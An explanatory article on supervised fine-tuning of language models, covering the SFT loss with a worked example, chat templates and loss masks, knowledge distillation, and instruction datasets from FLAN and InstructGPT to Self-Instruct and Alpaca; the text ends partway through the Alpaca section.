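# Supervised fine-tuning of language models: instruction tuning, distillation, dialogue data and reasoning traces

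## How supervised fine-tuning and distillation work

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a language model further on example answers. It follows pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict ordinary text. Developers collect requests, attach a good answer to each, and adjust the model to make those answers more probable. This can turn a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. It can also give a model a new format, a specialty, or the habit of writing out its reasoning before it answers.

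The example answers can come from people or from another model. Training on another model's outputs is called distillation. The model that supplies the outputs is the teacher, and the one that learns from them is the student. Distillation is some years older than chat assistants. It began as a way to shrink large networks, and at first the student learned to copy the teacher's probabilities rather than training on written answers.

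### Base models and assistants

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common word is often one token, and a rare word several. The tokens come from a fixed list called the vocabulary. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a model of about eight billion parameters whose vocabulary has 155,136 entries. That model fills in gaps in a text, but vocabularies of similar size are also usual in the more common kind of model, which predicts the next token. A next-token model takes the tokens so far and computes a number, called a logit, for every entry in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. To write text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again.

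Pretraining on a huge body of existing text produces a base model, which continues documents. If the document so far is a question, a plausible continuation may well be another question, since lists of questions are common in writing. In an example from the RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter, a base model given "What is the capital of France?" might continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, while a fine-tuned model answers that it is Paris. Fortune (2022) described the same behavior in GPT-3, OpenAI's large model at the time, which might respond to a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old with more requests of that sort.

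The base model usually still has the fact, and will probably supply the right word if given the opening "The capital of France is". OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) attributed the problem to the training objective, since GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word of internet text, not to do what a user wants. Fine-tuning changes which continuations are probable but keeps the underlying mechanism. The *Chat templates* guide from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and the software to train them, stresses that a chat model still only continues a sequence of tokens.

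### The loss, and one update by hand

A loss is a number that training tries to make small. For SFT it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the example answer. If $x$ is the request and $y$ is an answer of $n$ tokens, then

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $y_{<t}$ for the answer's tokens before position $t$. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. A token that the model predicts with certainty adds nothing to the loss. A token with a probability near zero adds a great deal.

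Suppose the request is the one about France and the example answer is "Paris." The answer has three tokens: the word, the full stop, and a special token that marks the end. Before training, the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.05 (all probabilities here are invented), because another question is the more likely continuation. After "Paris" it gives the full stop 0.50, and after the full stop it gives the end marker 0.10. The whole answer therefore has probability 0.05 × 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.0025, and the loss is 3.00 + 0.69 + 2.30 = 5.99.

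One update moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The effect is easiest to follow on the logits, where the downhill direction for each vocabulary entry is the target minus the current probability. The target is 1 for the example's token and 0 for every other token. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) pictures this as an arrow from the model's prediction to the target. Suppose the remaining probability at the first position is split into 0.60 for "What", 0.20 for "The" and 0.15 for a single stand-in for all other tokens. A step of size 1, which is far larger than a real one, raises the logit of "Paris" by 0.95 and lowers those of "What" by 0.60, "The" by 0.20 and the stand-in by 0.15. After softmax, the probability of "Paris" has risen from 0.05 to 0.17, and that of "What" has fallen from 0.60 to 0.44. "The" has risen slightly, to 0.22, even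 though its logit fell, because the logit of "What" fell further.

The same step at the other two positions gives the figures below. (The rivals there start at 0.30 and 0.20 after "Paris", and at 0.60 and 0.30 after the full stop.)

| Token of the answer | Probability before | Loss before | Probability after | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.050 | 3.00 | 0.172 | 1.76 |
| full stop | 0.500 | 0.69 | 0.681 | 0.38 |
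| end marker | 0.100 | 2.30 | 0.308 | 1.18 |
| whole answer | 0.0025 | 5.99 | 0.036 | 3.32 |

The answer is now about fourteen times as probable. Nearly all of the gain comes from the two tokens that previously had low probability.

The sketch moves the logits directly, whereas a real update changes parameters that all contexts share. An update on the France example therefore also shifts the model's predictions for Germany and for requests unrelated to geography. This is how a few thousand examples can change the model's answers to requests the examples don't cover, and how fine-tuning can have unintended effects.

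The model predicted the full stop with "Paris" already in front of it, although it would rarely have produced "Paris" by itself. During SFT, the model predicts every token from the example's earlier tokens. Engineers call this teacher forcing, where the "teacher" is the example text, not a teacher model. It lets the computer score all positions of an answer at once, but it gives the model no practice in recovering from its own mistakes, which can build up over a long answer.

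SFT uses the same loss as pretraining, but with different data and settings. The learning rate, which scales each step, is typically ten to a hundred times smaller in SFT than in pretraining, according to the RLHF Book. For OLMo 2, an openly documented family of models, the peak rate was 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining and 1 × 10⁻⁵ in SFT. Batches are also smaller in SFT. Each pretraining step of the seven-billion-parameter OLMo 2 covered 1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens, while each SFT step covered 256 requests with their answers.

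### The chat template and the loss mask

A chat template is a fixed pattern of special tokens that developers wrap around every message, both in training and in use. A language model only continues a single sequence of tokens, so the template marks where the user's words stop and the model's answer starts. Hugging Face gives a training example with one question and one answer. The sequence consists of a marker for the user's turn, the question "Which is bigger, the moon or the sun?", an end marker, a marker for the assistant's turn, the answer "The sun.", and another end marker.

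When someone uses the model, the software builds the same string up to and including the marker for the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. If the software leaves that marker out, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. Templates differ between models, even between two trained from the same base model, and using the wrong markers can make the answers drastically worse.

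The loss mask settles which tokens of the string count. In the usual arrangement only the answer and its end marker do. The loss leaves out the user's marker, the question and the assistant's marker, so the model gets no training in writing questions. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer* documentation makes this the default for data that comes as request and answer. The masked tokens still enter the model as input, and the answer's probabilities depend on them. They just add no terms of their own to the sum. Including the end marker matters more than it may seem, because that is how the model learns to stop. (With several turns, developers must also choose which of the assistant's replies count.)

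The RLHF Book includes a small training run that fine-tunes a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model on No Robots, a set of human-written examples, and prints the model's answers to the same prompts every 50 steps. At first the model rambles, repeats the prompt and produces garbled role markers. After a few hundred steps, it gives short answers and then stops generating text.

The usual mask may not be the best one. In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) replaced the all-or-nothing mask with two weights between 0 and 1, one for the tokens of the request and one for those of the answer. The usual mask is the pair (0, 1), and treating the whole string as in pretraining is (1, 1). They trained five base models on three datasets with 35 pairs of weights for each combination, which gave 525 models. When scores were averaged over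 five benchmarks, the usual mask was not the best choice for any of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, and the pretraining setting was best for only one. A low to moderate weight on the request with a moderate to high weight on the answer did better, and the best pair gave an average relative gain of about 6.55%.

That average somewhat overstates the benefit of the alternative. The gain was below 5% in nine of the 15 combinations, and most of the average comes from the six combinations with gains above 10%. The best of 35 settings will also tend to look good partly by luck, because it was picked on the same benchmarks that measure the gain. The best weights differed from case to case, so there is no single better pair to adopt. The usual mask seems to be a reasonable convention that careful tuning can often beat, sometimes by a lot. Surprisingly, in the same experiments, training on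 the requests alone, with no answers in the loss, often improved instruction following over the base model. Some of the effect of SFT seems to come from making the model familiar with the kind of text it will process.

### Soft targets

In the France example, the target was 1 for one token and 0 for the other hundred thousand or so. The earlier form of distillation used a target that contained more information. Averaging the predictions of many networks improves accuracy, but running many networks for every user takes too much computation. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) therefore wanted to move what the large system had learned into one small network. Rich Caruana and collaborators had already done this by having the small network match the large one's logits.

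Their idea was that a classifier's wrong answers carry information. A good image classifier will very rarely take a BMW for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still many times more probable than taking it for a carrot. The correct label, "BMW", contains nothing about this. The difficulty is that the teacher's probabilities for wrong classes are often so small that they hardly affect the loss. Hinton and his co-authors therefore divided the logits $z_i$ by a temperature $T$ before the softmax:

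$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

At $T = 1$ this is the ordinary softmax, and a higher $T$ flattens the probabilities. The student learns to match the flattened probabilities (the "soft targets") at the same high temperature, then uses $T = 1$ after training.

Take a teacher with invented logits of 10 for BMW, 4 for garbage truck and −2 for carrot:

| Target for the student | BMW | Garbage truck | Carrot |
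|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Teacher at T = 1 | 0.9975 | 0.0025 | 0.000006 |
| Teacher at T = 4 | 0.786 | 0.175 | 0.039 |

An untrained student might give each class a probability of one third. The push on each logit is again proportional to the target minus the student's probability. With the correct label alone, training pushes the truck and carrot logits down equally hard, by 0.333 each. With the teacher's probabilities at $T = 1$, the pushes are 0.331 and 0.333, which barely distinguishes the two mistakes. At $T = 4$ they are 0.158 and 0.294, leaving out a factor of one quarter shared by all classes, so training pushes carrot down almost twice as hard as truck. The student can thus learn from a single picture that BMWs look more like trucks than like carrots. The teacher's probabilities can also distinguish examples within a class. Two handwritten 2s have the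 same label, but the probabilities can show that one resembles a 3 and the other a 7.

As the temperature $T$ rises, the gradients from soft targets shrink roughly as $1/T^2$. One factor of $1/T$ comes from dividing the logits by $T$, and the other from the flattening, which brings the teacher's and student's probabilities closer together. Hinton and colleagues recommend combining soft targets with correct labels, which requires multiplying the soft-target loss by $T^2$ to keep the two in balance. At very high temperatures, if the logits average zero for each example, the method turns into Caruana's matching of logits. The student then copies even the teacher's very negative logits, which may be mostly noise. In Hinton and colleagues' experiments, a very small student with 30 units per layer did best at temperatures between 2.5 and 4.

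On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the large network made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller student network made 146 when it trained on the labels alone, and 74 when it also had to match the large network's soft targets at a temperature of 20. In another experiment, the student saw no 3s during training, but it still recognised 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test set (87%). That rose to 98.6% after raising one parameter that had made the student too reluctant to answer "3", though the size of this correction was chosen on the test set itself. The student had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities that the large network gave to "3" for images of other digits.

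The speech recognition experiment shows how much more information a soft target can carry than a label. Training on 3% of the data with ordinary labels gave 44.5% accuracy on short frames of sound, with severe overfitting. Training on the same 3% with soft targets gave 57.0%, close to the 58.9% from ordinary training on the full dataset. However, the teacher had trained on the full dataset, so its soft targets indirectly gave the student information from the other 97%.

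### Whole sentences from the teacher

A classifier gives one answer per input. A translation system, like a chat model, produces a sequence, and Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, asked what distillation should mean there. The direct extension, which they called word-level distillation, applies soft targets at every position. The student sees the correct translation up to some word and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for the next one. But this matches the teacher one word at a time, along a sentence that the teacher did not write. They also wanted the student to match the teacher's probabilities for complete sentences. With $s$ for the source sentence, $\mathbf{t}$ for a possible translation, $q$ for the teacher and $p$ for the student, the loss is

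$$L_{\text{seq}} = -\sum_{\mathbf{t}} q(\mathbf{t} \mid s)\, \log p(\mathbf{t} \mid s)$$

The sum has a term for every possible translation, which is too many to compute. With the paper's 50,000-word vocabulary, there are about 10⁹⁴ strings of twenty words.

The sum can be estimated by sampling translations from the teacher and averaging the student's loss over them, because it is the student's average loss on translations drawn from the teacher. Suppose the teacher gives three translations of a sentence the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A thousand samples will contain roughly 500, 300 and 200 copies of them. Ordinary training on these samples has an average loss very close to $L_{\text{seq}}$, which is lowest when the student gives the three translations the same probabilities as the teacher. Minimising $L_{\text{seq}}$ therefore also minimises one form of the KL divergence, a measure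 of how far one distribution is from another. The student learns the teacher's probabilities from how often each translation appears in the text, without being given the probabilities themselves.

Kim and Rush noted this option but used a cruder one. For each source sentence, they kept only the most probable teacher translation that beam search could find. Beam search builds a sentence word by word while keeping a handful of the most probable partial sentences. In the example above, the pile would then hold a thousand copies of the first translation, and the student's loss would be lowest with all its probability on that one sentence. The full method is to train a teacher, have it translate the training sentences, and train the student on those translations in the ordinary way.

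Sentence-level distillation worked better than word-level distillation for English to German translation. The student had 84 million parameters and the teacher had 221 million. The student scored 14.7 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, when it was trained on human translations and chose the most probable word at each step. Word-level distillation raised the score to 15.4, and sentence-level distillation raised it to 18.9. With beam search, the three scores were closer, at 17.6, 17.7 and 19.0. For Thai to English, sentence-level distillation scored higher than word-level distillation without beam search (12.8 against 11.8) but slightly lower with it (13.4 against 13.6).

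It is less clear why sequence-level distillation works. Kim and Rush expected the teacher's most probable translation to carry a large part of its probability, which would have made it a fair substitute for the whole distribution. They measured an average of only 1.3% for English-German, which is high for a single sentence but too low to represent the whole distribution. Their explanation was that a small student does better when it doesn't have to spread its capacity over everything the teacher might produce, and the figures fit this. The distilled student put 16.9% of its probability on its own most probable translation, against 0.9% for the student without distillation. Its translations improved even though it became much worse at predicting human ones, with its perplexity (lower is better) rising from 8.2 to 22.7. *Explaining Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation as Data-Augmentation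 for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) instead treats the teacher's sentences as extra training data.

Sampling answers from a teacher is, in principle, closer to the full objective than Kim and Rush's method. However, one answer per request is a small sample of the teacher's distribution, and selecting among the answers, such as keeping only the correct ones, skews the distribution again.

### Distillation from text is ordinary SFT

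The third step of the recipe uses the SFT loss from the France example, with the teacher's sentence in place of a human one. Most of what language model developers now call distillation has this form. The Chinese company DeepSeek released smaller "distilled" models alongside its reasoning model R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), it made them by fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, for two to three passes over 800,000 examples. The listed settings include no temperature or soft targets. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) points out that DeepSeek did this instead of running reinforcement learning (RL) on the small models. In RL, the model writes its own attempts instead of learning from supplied answers, and a person, another model or an automatic check scores them. Training then makes high-scoring attempts more probable and low-scoring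 ones less probable.

Text carries less information than soft targets, since it shows only one token at each position, while the teacher had a probability for every entry in its vocabulary. But text from any model can be used to train any other. Matching probabilities token by token requires access to the teacher's probabilities and, in the simple form, a vocabulary that teacher and student share. Even closely related models can have different vocabularies. The model in *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* has 155,136 tokens, and its direct predecessor had 126,464.

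The kinds of fine-tuning therefore differ mainly in who wrote the examples and what the examples contain. In *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) give the loss for reasoning models as the same sum over tokens, but with answers that consist of long reasoning followed by a conclusion. They write that training on such text compels a model to learn how problem-solving really works. The loss by itself doesn't guarantee this, because it rewards the tokens of a decisive step and a filler phrase in the same way. It also gives long texts much more influence than short ones. When the loss is averaged over all tokens in the data, as is usual, a reasoning text of 10,000 tokens contributes as many terms as 2,500 answers the length of "The sun."

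## Task instructions and human-written answers, 2021 to 2022

The first large collections of instruction data reused labelled datasets that researchers in natural language processing had built for single tasks, such as translation, sentiment analysis or answering questions about a passage. In 2021 several groups reworded these datasets as requests and trained one model on dozens of them together, to see whether it could then do kinds of task that were not in the training data. At about the same time, OpenAI instead paid people to write both requests and answers.

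### Turning a dataset into requests

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A record in such a dataset has a premise, a hypothesis and a number for the relation between them, for example 0 if the hypothesis follows, 1 if the premise leaves it open and 2 if the premise contradicts it. Take an invented record with the premise "The museum is closed on Sundays", the hypothesis "You can visit the museum on Sunday afternoon" and the label 2. A template is a piece of text with gaps for the two sentences, plus a rule that turns the label into words. Two templates make two training examples out of this record:

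| Request | Answer |
|---|---|
| If "The museum is closed on Sundays" is true, is it also true that "You can visit the museum on Sunday afternoon"? | No |
| Here is a notice: The museum is closed on Sundays. A friend tells me: You can visit the museum on Sunday afternoon. Does the notice support my friend, contradict my friend, or leave the matter open? | It contradicts your friend. |

A template can also reverse the task, for example by asking for a sentence that contradicts the premise and using the hypothesis as the answer. Templates reuse existing labels, so a few hours of template writing can produce hundreds of thousands of examples. The training is ordinary SFT, although the answers are often only a word or two long.

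### FLAN

The first large test of this idea produced Google's FLAN model. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) sorted 62 datasets into 12 types of task and wrote ten templates for each dataset, up to three of which reversed the task. They then fine-tuned a base model with 137 billion parameters for 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens, or about 246 million tokens in total. This is roughly a ten-thousandth of the 2.49 trillion tokens in the model's pretraining collection.

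To test the model on inference, they removed every inference dataset from the mixture, along with the datasets on paraphrase, which is a similar task, and trained on the rest. They repeated this for each type of task, so FLAN is a family of models, each with different tasks left out of its training. Some earlier work had counted a dataset as unseen even if the model had trained on other datasets for the same task, which is a much easier test.

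Most of the tests were zero-shot, meaning that the prompt contained no solved examples, whereas a few-shot prompt includes some. Zero-shot FLAN scored higher than zero-shot GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 20 of 25 datasets, and higher than few-shot GPT-3 on 10. These counts use the FLAN prompt template that did best on separate development data. GPT-3 and FLAN also had different pretraining, so FLAN's own base model is a more direct comparison. Instruction tuning improved that model's scores on most datasets. The exceptions were commonsense and pronoun-resolution tasks written as unfinished sentences, where FLAN beat the base model on only three of seven. Instructions add little to these tasks because a base model already completes sentences.

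Wei and colleagues then varied the recipe in three ways.

"Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners" (2021) added task types to the training mixture one at a time, from one to seven, and tested on three other types. The average score on those three rose with each addition except sentiment analysis, and had not levelled off at seven.

Wei and colleagues also repeated the training on models of five sizes. The models with 68 and 137 billion parameters improved on unseen tasks, while those with 8 billion or fewer got worse. They suggested that about 40 training tasks might take up all of a small model's capacity, while a large model has room left to learn to follow instructions in general.

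Finally, they removed the instructions from training. One model was trained only on inputs and outputs, such as an English sentence followed by its French translation. Another was trained with the dataset's name in front of each input. Both did much worse on unseen tasks than the model trained with full instructions. The first comparison is a little unfair, because that model was tested with instructions but never trained on them. The second is stronger evidence, since the model did worse even when the test prompts used dataset names as in training. Training on many tasks doesn't seem to account for the gains by itself, and the wording seems to matter.

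### T0 and the question of small models

A few weeks after FLAN, *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021) contradicted the finding on small models. It presented T0, a model with 11 billion parameters that matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets from four types of task it had not trained on. A version with 3 billion parameters also gained from the training.

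Sanh and colleagues offered two explanations for the disagreement. The first was that T0 started from T5, which was pretrained to fill in missing stretches of text and only later trained to continue text. The second was that their templates were more varied. The 36 contributors were encouraged to be creative when writing them, and one template casts the user as a Quora administrator who wants to know whether to merge two questions. Going from one template per dataset to an average of 5.7 raised the median score on 8 of the 11 test datasets and narrowed the spread of scores across wordings on 7, whereas Wei and colleagues had found almost no benefit from extra templates.

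Later results make it unlikely that T5's pretraining is necessary. When researchers fine-tuned LLaMA in 2023, which was pretrained only to continue text, the version with 7 billion parameters gained more than the larger ones. Their data was broader than FLAN's and partly generated by other models, so the comparison is inexact, but a fixed threshold above 8 billion parameters looks wrong.

The T0 paper, by Sanh and colleagues, also found that GPT-3 was sensitive to prompt wording. They gave GPT-3 ten wordings of one inference task. The wording from GPT-3's own evaluation gave 58.8% accuracy, and the other nine gave a median of 53%, about the same as guessing. Much of the practical benefit of instruction tuning may come from reducing this sensitivity, since ordinary users don't test ten wordings.

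### More tasks, and worked solutions

The collections grew quickly. *Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) gathered 1,616 tasks of 76 types from 88 contributors, partly through a public call. Each task had a definition and examples of good and bad answers. The definitions averaged 57 words, compared with 8 in FLAN. The paper's 11-billion-parameter model, Tk-Instruct, beat OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT by 9.9 ROUGE-L points on 119 unseen English tasks. ROUGE-L measures overlap with a reference answer. Tk-Instruct had an advantage because it had trained on hundreds of other tasks in exactly the same layout.

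Google then merged most of the public collections into one collection of 1,836 tasks and added reasoning problems with short step-by-step solutions. Chung and colleagues used it in *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models* (2022) to train Flan-PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters, and a series of smaller Flan-T5 models. In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) tested the parts of the method separately on T5 models, mostly the one with 3 billion parameters, so the figures below are not for Flan-PaLM.

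They trained on random subsets of the tasks, ranging in size from 8 to the full collection. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects that was not in the training data, each doubling of the number of tasks raised scores by about the same amount, except for the smallest model, which peaked early. Scores on tasks that were in the training data peaked at around 200 tasks and then fell slightly, with smaller drops for larger models.

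The number of tasks is a crude measure of a collection's value. Removing Super-NaturalInstructions, which supplied more than 1,500 tasks, from an equally weighted mixture lowered the MMLU score from 47.3 to 46.8, while removing the original FLAN data, with its 62 datasets, lowered it to 45.7. Removing reversed tasks from the final recipe lowered MMLU from 50.3 to 41.7, a larger drop than from removing any other ingredient.

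Worked solutions helped mainly where the test also called for step-by-step reasoning. When Longpre and colleagues dropped them from the equally weighted mixture, the average on such tests fell from 41.4 to 29.1, while dropping any other source left it at 38.6 or higher. The effect on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult tasks, is harder to read. Its step-by-step score fell from 33.9 to 18.2 without worked solutions, but it fell even further, to 15.7, when the worked solutions stayed and the reversed tasks went. (Training on worked solutions later became a method of its own.)

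### The demonstrations behind InstructGPT

OpenAI started from what its customers wanted to do with GPT-3, whereas academic datasets consist of tasks that are easy to score. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company used a screening test to select about 40 contractors, hired through Upwork and Scale AI, and had them write good answers, called demonstrations.

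Customers seldom sent plain instructions to GPT-3, so at first the contractors also wrote requests, some freely and some based on the uses people had described when applying for access. OpenAI trained a first model on this material and released it to customers in early 2021. It then included customers' requests to that model in the next dataset.

The SFT training set had 12,725 prompts, of which contractors wrote 11,295 and customers 1,430. The prompts were less varied than this total suggests, because OpenAI often made several training examples from one instruction by combining it with different solved examples. The demonstrations were short, averaging 38 tokens for contractors' prompts and 88 for customers'. OpenAI trained the model on the data for 16 passes. The loss on held-out examples started to worsen after the first pass, but human ratings kept improving. The probability the model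 assigned to the reference answers was evidently a poor predictor of how much people liked its own answers.

Two further steps turned the SFT model into InstructGPT. Contractors ranked several outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and a second model learned to predict their rankings. Its scores then guided RL on the SFT model. In the best-known results, raters preferred the final model's answers to those of GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and they preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion.

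Raters ranked GPT-3 last, GPT-3 with a carefully chosen few-shot prompt above it, and the SFT model, trained on about 13,000 demonstrations, above both. Two of the researchers had found the prompt by holding a contest in which they spent an hour each. RL brought a further gain, with raters preferring InstructGPT to the SFT model 73% of the time. SFT also took little computation, at 4.9 petaflop/s-days compared with 60 for RL and 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3.

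Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on the FLAN and T0 data, using about a million examples from each. On customers' requests, these models did about as well as GPT-3 with its good prompt. Raters preferred the FLAN model to the SFT model only 30% of the time, and the T0 model only 27%. Ouyang and colleagues offered the mix of requests as an explanation. Classification and question answering made up about 18% of what customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

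Super-NaturalInstructions found the opposite, with a small model trained on academic tasks beating InstructGPT. The two results are compatible because each model did better on requests that resembled its own training data. Neither test shows which model follows instructions better in general.

The final model still made simple mistakes. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it accepted the premise and offered several theories. It also hedged on questions with clear answers and had trouble with requests that combined several conditions. The measure of success was narrow, since the raters were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time. But a separate group of raters who had written none of the training data had similar preferences, so the model had not simply learned the preferences of the people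 who trained it.

### No best dataset

*How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang, Ivison and colleagues, 2023) compared 12 public datasets by fine-tuning the same base model, LLaMA with 13 billion parameters, on each of them and on two mixtures. The table gives the results for the human-written data. MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard are the tests mentioned above, GSM consists of school mathematics problems, and TyDiQA has questions in 11 languages. The last column is the share of open-ended requests on which GPT-4, as judge, preferred the model's answer to one from Davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

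| Training data | MMLU | GSM | BIG-Bench Hard | TyDiQA | Programming | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 42.3 | 14.5 | 39.3 | 43.2 | 28.6 | – |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 49.7 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 50.2 | 12.9 | 4.2 |
| Flan collection | 50.6 | 20.0 | 40.8 | 47.2 | 16.8 | 3.2 |
| Worked solutions | 44.2 | 40.0 | 41.9 | 47.8 | 23.7 | 6.0 |
| Dolly (written from scratch) | 45.6 | 18.0 | 28.4 | 46.5 | 31.0 | 13.7 |
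| Open Assistant (written from scratch) | 43.3 | 15.0 | 39.6 | 33.4 | 31.9 | 58.1 |
| Mixture of the last four | 50.2 | 38.5 | 39.6 | 47.0 | 25.0 | 35.0 |

No dataset was best at everything. The Flan data gave the highest MMLU score of all 12 and the lowest score on open-ended requests. The best datasets for programming and open-ended requests were generated by other models. The mixture was rarely the best on any single measure, but it had a higher average score than any dataset in it.

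Training on Super-NaturalInstructions cut the score on BIG-Bench Hard from 39.3 to 4.5. The model is unlikely to have lost that much reasoning ability, since its MMLU score rose by seven points. The tests require step-by-step solutions, but the training answers averaged 39 tokens and contained almost no reasoning, so the model had probably learned to answer every prompt briefly. Wang, Ivison and colleagues also suspected that the datasets had made the model forget some of its habit of working step by step.

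Answer length also makes the scores in the open-ended column harder to interpret. Flan answers averaged 31 tokens and Open Assistant answers 213. Across the datasets, GPT-4's verdicts correlated at 0.96 with the number of different tokens in a model's answers. The 3.2% score therefore exaggerates how bad the Flan-trained model was, although a one-line answer is inadequate when a user asks for a cover letter.

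The same human-written mixture raised scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge, by eight points at 13 billion parameters but by only 1.7 at 65 billion. At the larger size, scores on BIG-Bench Hard and programming fell slightly, while mathematics still rose by ten points. The choice of base model also mattered more than most choices of data. Four base models of about 7 billion parameters, all trained on the same partly model-written mixture, had MMLU scores ranging from 32.6 to 49.2. These results fit the view that instruction tuning mostly changes how a model uses what it has already learned. The training made models respond to unseen requests in a usable form and made them much more convenient for people who don't write careful prompts. It added little knowledge, and the answers took on the length and style of the examples.

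### What became of this data

Converted datasets have since moved to an earlier stage of training. Many developers now add a midtraining stage between pretraining and SFT, in which the model trains further on a smaller and better selection of text. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the Flan data made up between a ninth and a sixth of the midtraining mixtures for OLMo 2. In its successor, described in *Olmo 3* (2025), the share fell to 5%, or 5 billion of 100 billion tokens. The developers kept the Flan data because it improved question answering in trial runs. They also added 1.1 billion tokens of newer instruction data to prepare the model for SFT, separating messages with blank lines instead of chat-template markers. They left such data out of pretraining, partly because it has an outsized effect on benchmark scores and would have confused their comparisons of other sources.

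The SFT stage now serves more purposes. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) still lists instruction following, answer format and the chat template, and adds long reasoning. In the mixture for *Rufus-Air* (2026), records of models using tools are the largest category by number of examples. Datasets have also grown. InstructGPT used 13,000 demonstrations, while *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) reports that modern datasets often contain millions of examples, some human-written and some synthetic.

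Human-written requests have kept their usefulness better than human-written answers. *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2025) paired requests from real conversations with model-written answers, and the resulting datasets worked better than ones written entirely by models.

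## Answers written by stronger chat models, from late 2022

Writing good answers by hand is slow and expensive, and OpenAI did not release the ones it used to train InstructGPT. From late 2022, researchers had language models write the training examples instead. Within months, small open models were giving answers that people rated almost as highly as ChatGPT's. It was much less clear whether the small models had gained any of the stronger models' ability, and this led to a wider dispute over how much fine-tuning can add to a model.

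### Self-Instruct

Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, needed very little human writing. They and their labmates wrote 175 tasks, each with an instruction and one solved example, and GPT-3 generated the rest. Because this was the base model, they couldn't ask it for more tasks, so they gave it a list to continue. The prompt opened with a line about coming up with a series of tasks, followed by eight numbered instructions, six from the human-written tasks and two from GPT-3's earlier output. It ended with "Task 9:", and GPT-3 wrote the ninth task and usually several more.

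GPT-3 then wrote an input and an answer for each new instruction, for instance a paragraph and its summary. Writing the input first worked badly for classification tasks, where the answer is one of a few labels. If the task was to detect grammatical errors, for example, GPT-3 usually wrote sentences without any, so most of the answers would have been the same. Wang, Kordi and colleagues therefore had GPT-3 pick out the classification tasks, using 31 solved examples, and for these write the label first and then an input to fit it.

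Finally, a filter limited repetition by adding a new instruction to the pool only if its ROUGE-L overlap with every existing instruction was below 0.7. It also dropped instructions about images or graphs, examples that gave different answers to the same input, and answers that just repeated the input. The surviving instructions could appear in later prompts, so the collection gradually moved away from its seeds.

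This produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 solved examples and cost about $600 in OpenAI fees. The answers averaged 19 words. One of the researchers checked 200 examples and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the answers were acceptable and 54% of the examples had no faults.

Fine-tuning GPT-3 on this flawed data cost another $338 and raised its score on the 119 unseen tasks of Super-NaturalInstructions from 6.8 to 39.9 ROUGE-L. Davinci-001, an early InstructGPT model that OpenAI had trained on human demonstrations, scored 40.8. Much of the rise came from GPT-3 learning to stop instead of rambling, so it overstates the gain in ability. Still, when the researchers rated answers to 252 requests they had written themselves, the new model was only five percentage points behind Davinci-001.

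Wang, Kordi and colleagues trained GPT-3 on examples it had generated itself, nearly half of which had some fault. The model can hardly have learned new facts from its own output, so the training must mostly have brought out abilities it already had. Human ratings stayed almost flat after 16,000 instructions. Better answers helped more than additional ones. When the researchers kept the requests but had the newer Davinci-003 write the answers, the resulting model did 10% better.

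### Alpaca and WizardLM

Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, used the same 175 seeds and a simpler procedure, and had the stronger teacher, Davinci-003, write both requests and answers from the start. This produced 52,000 examples for less than $500. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, Meta's open base model, took three hours on eight GPUs and cost under $100.

Five of the authors compared Alpaca's answers with those of its teacher, Davinci-003, without knowing which model had written which. They preferred Alpaca's in 90 comparisons and Davinci-003's in 89, but acknowledged that the test was small. They also found that Alpaca stated falsehoods more often than its teacher. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, which it was only until 1974. Alpaca's answers were shorter than ChatGPT's because Davinci-003's were short.

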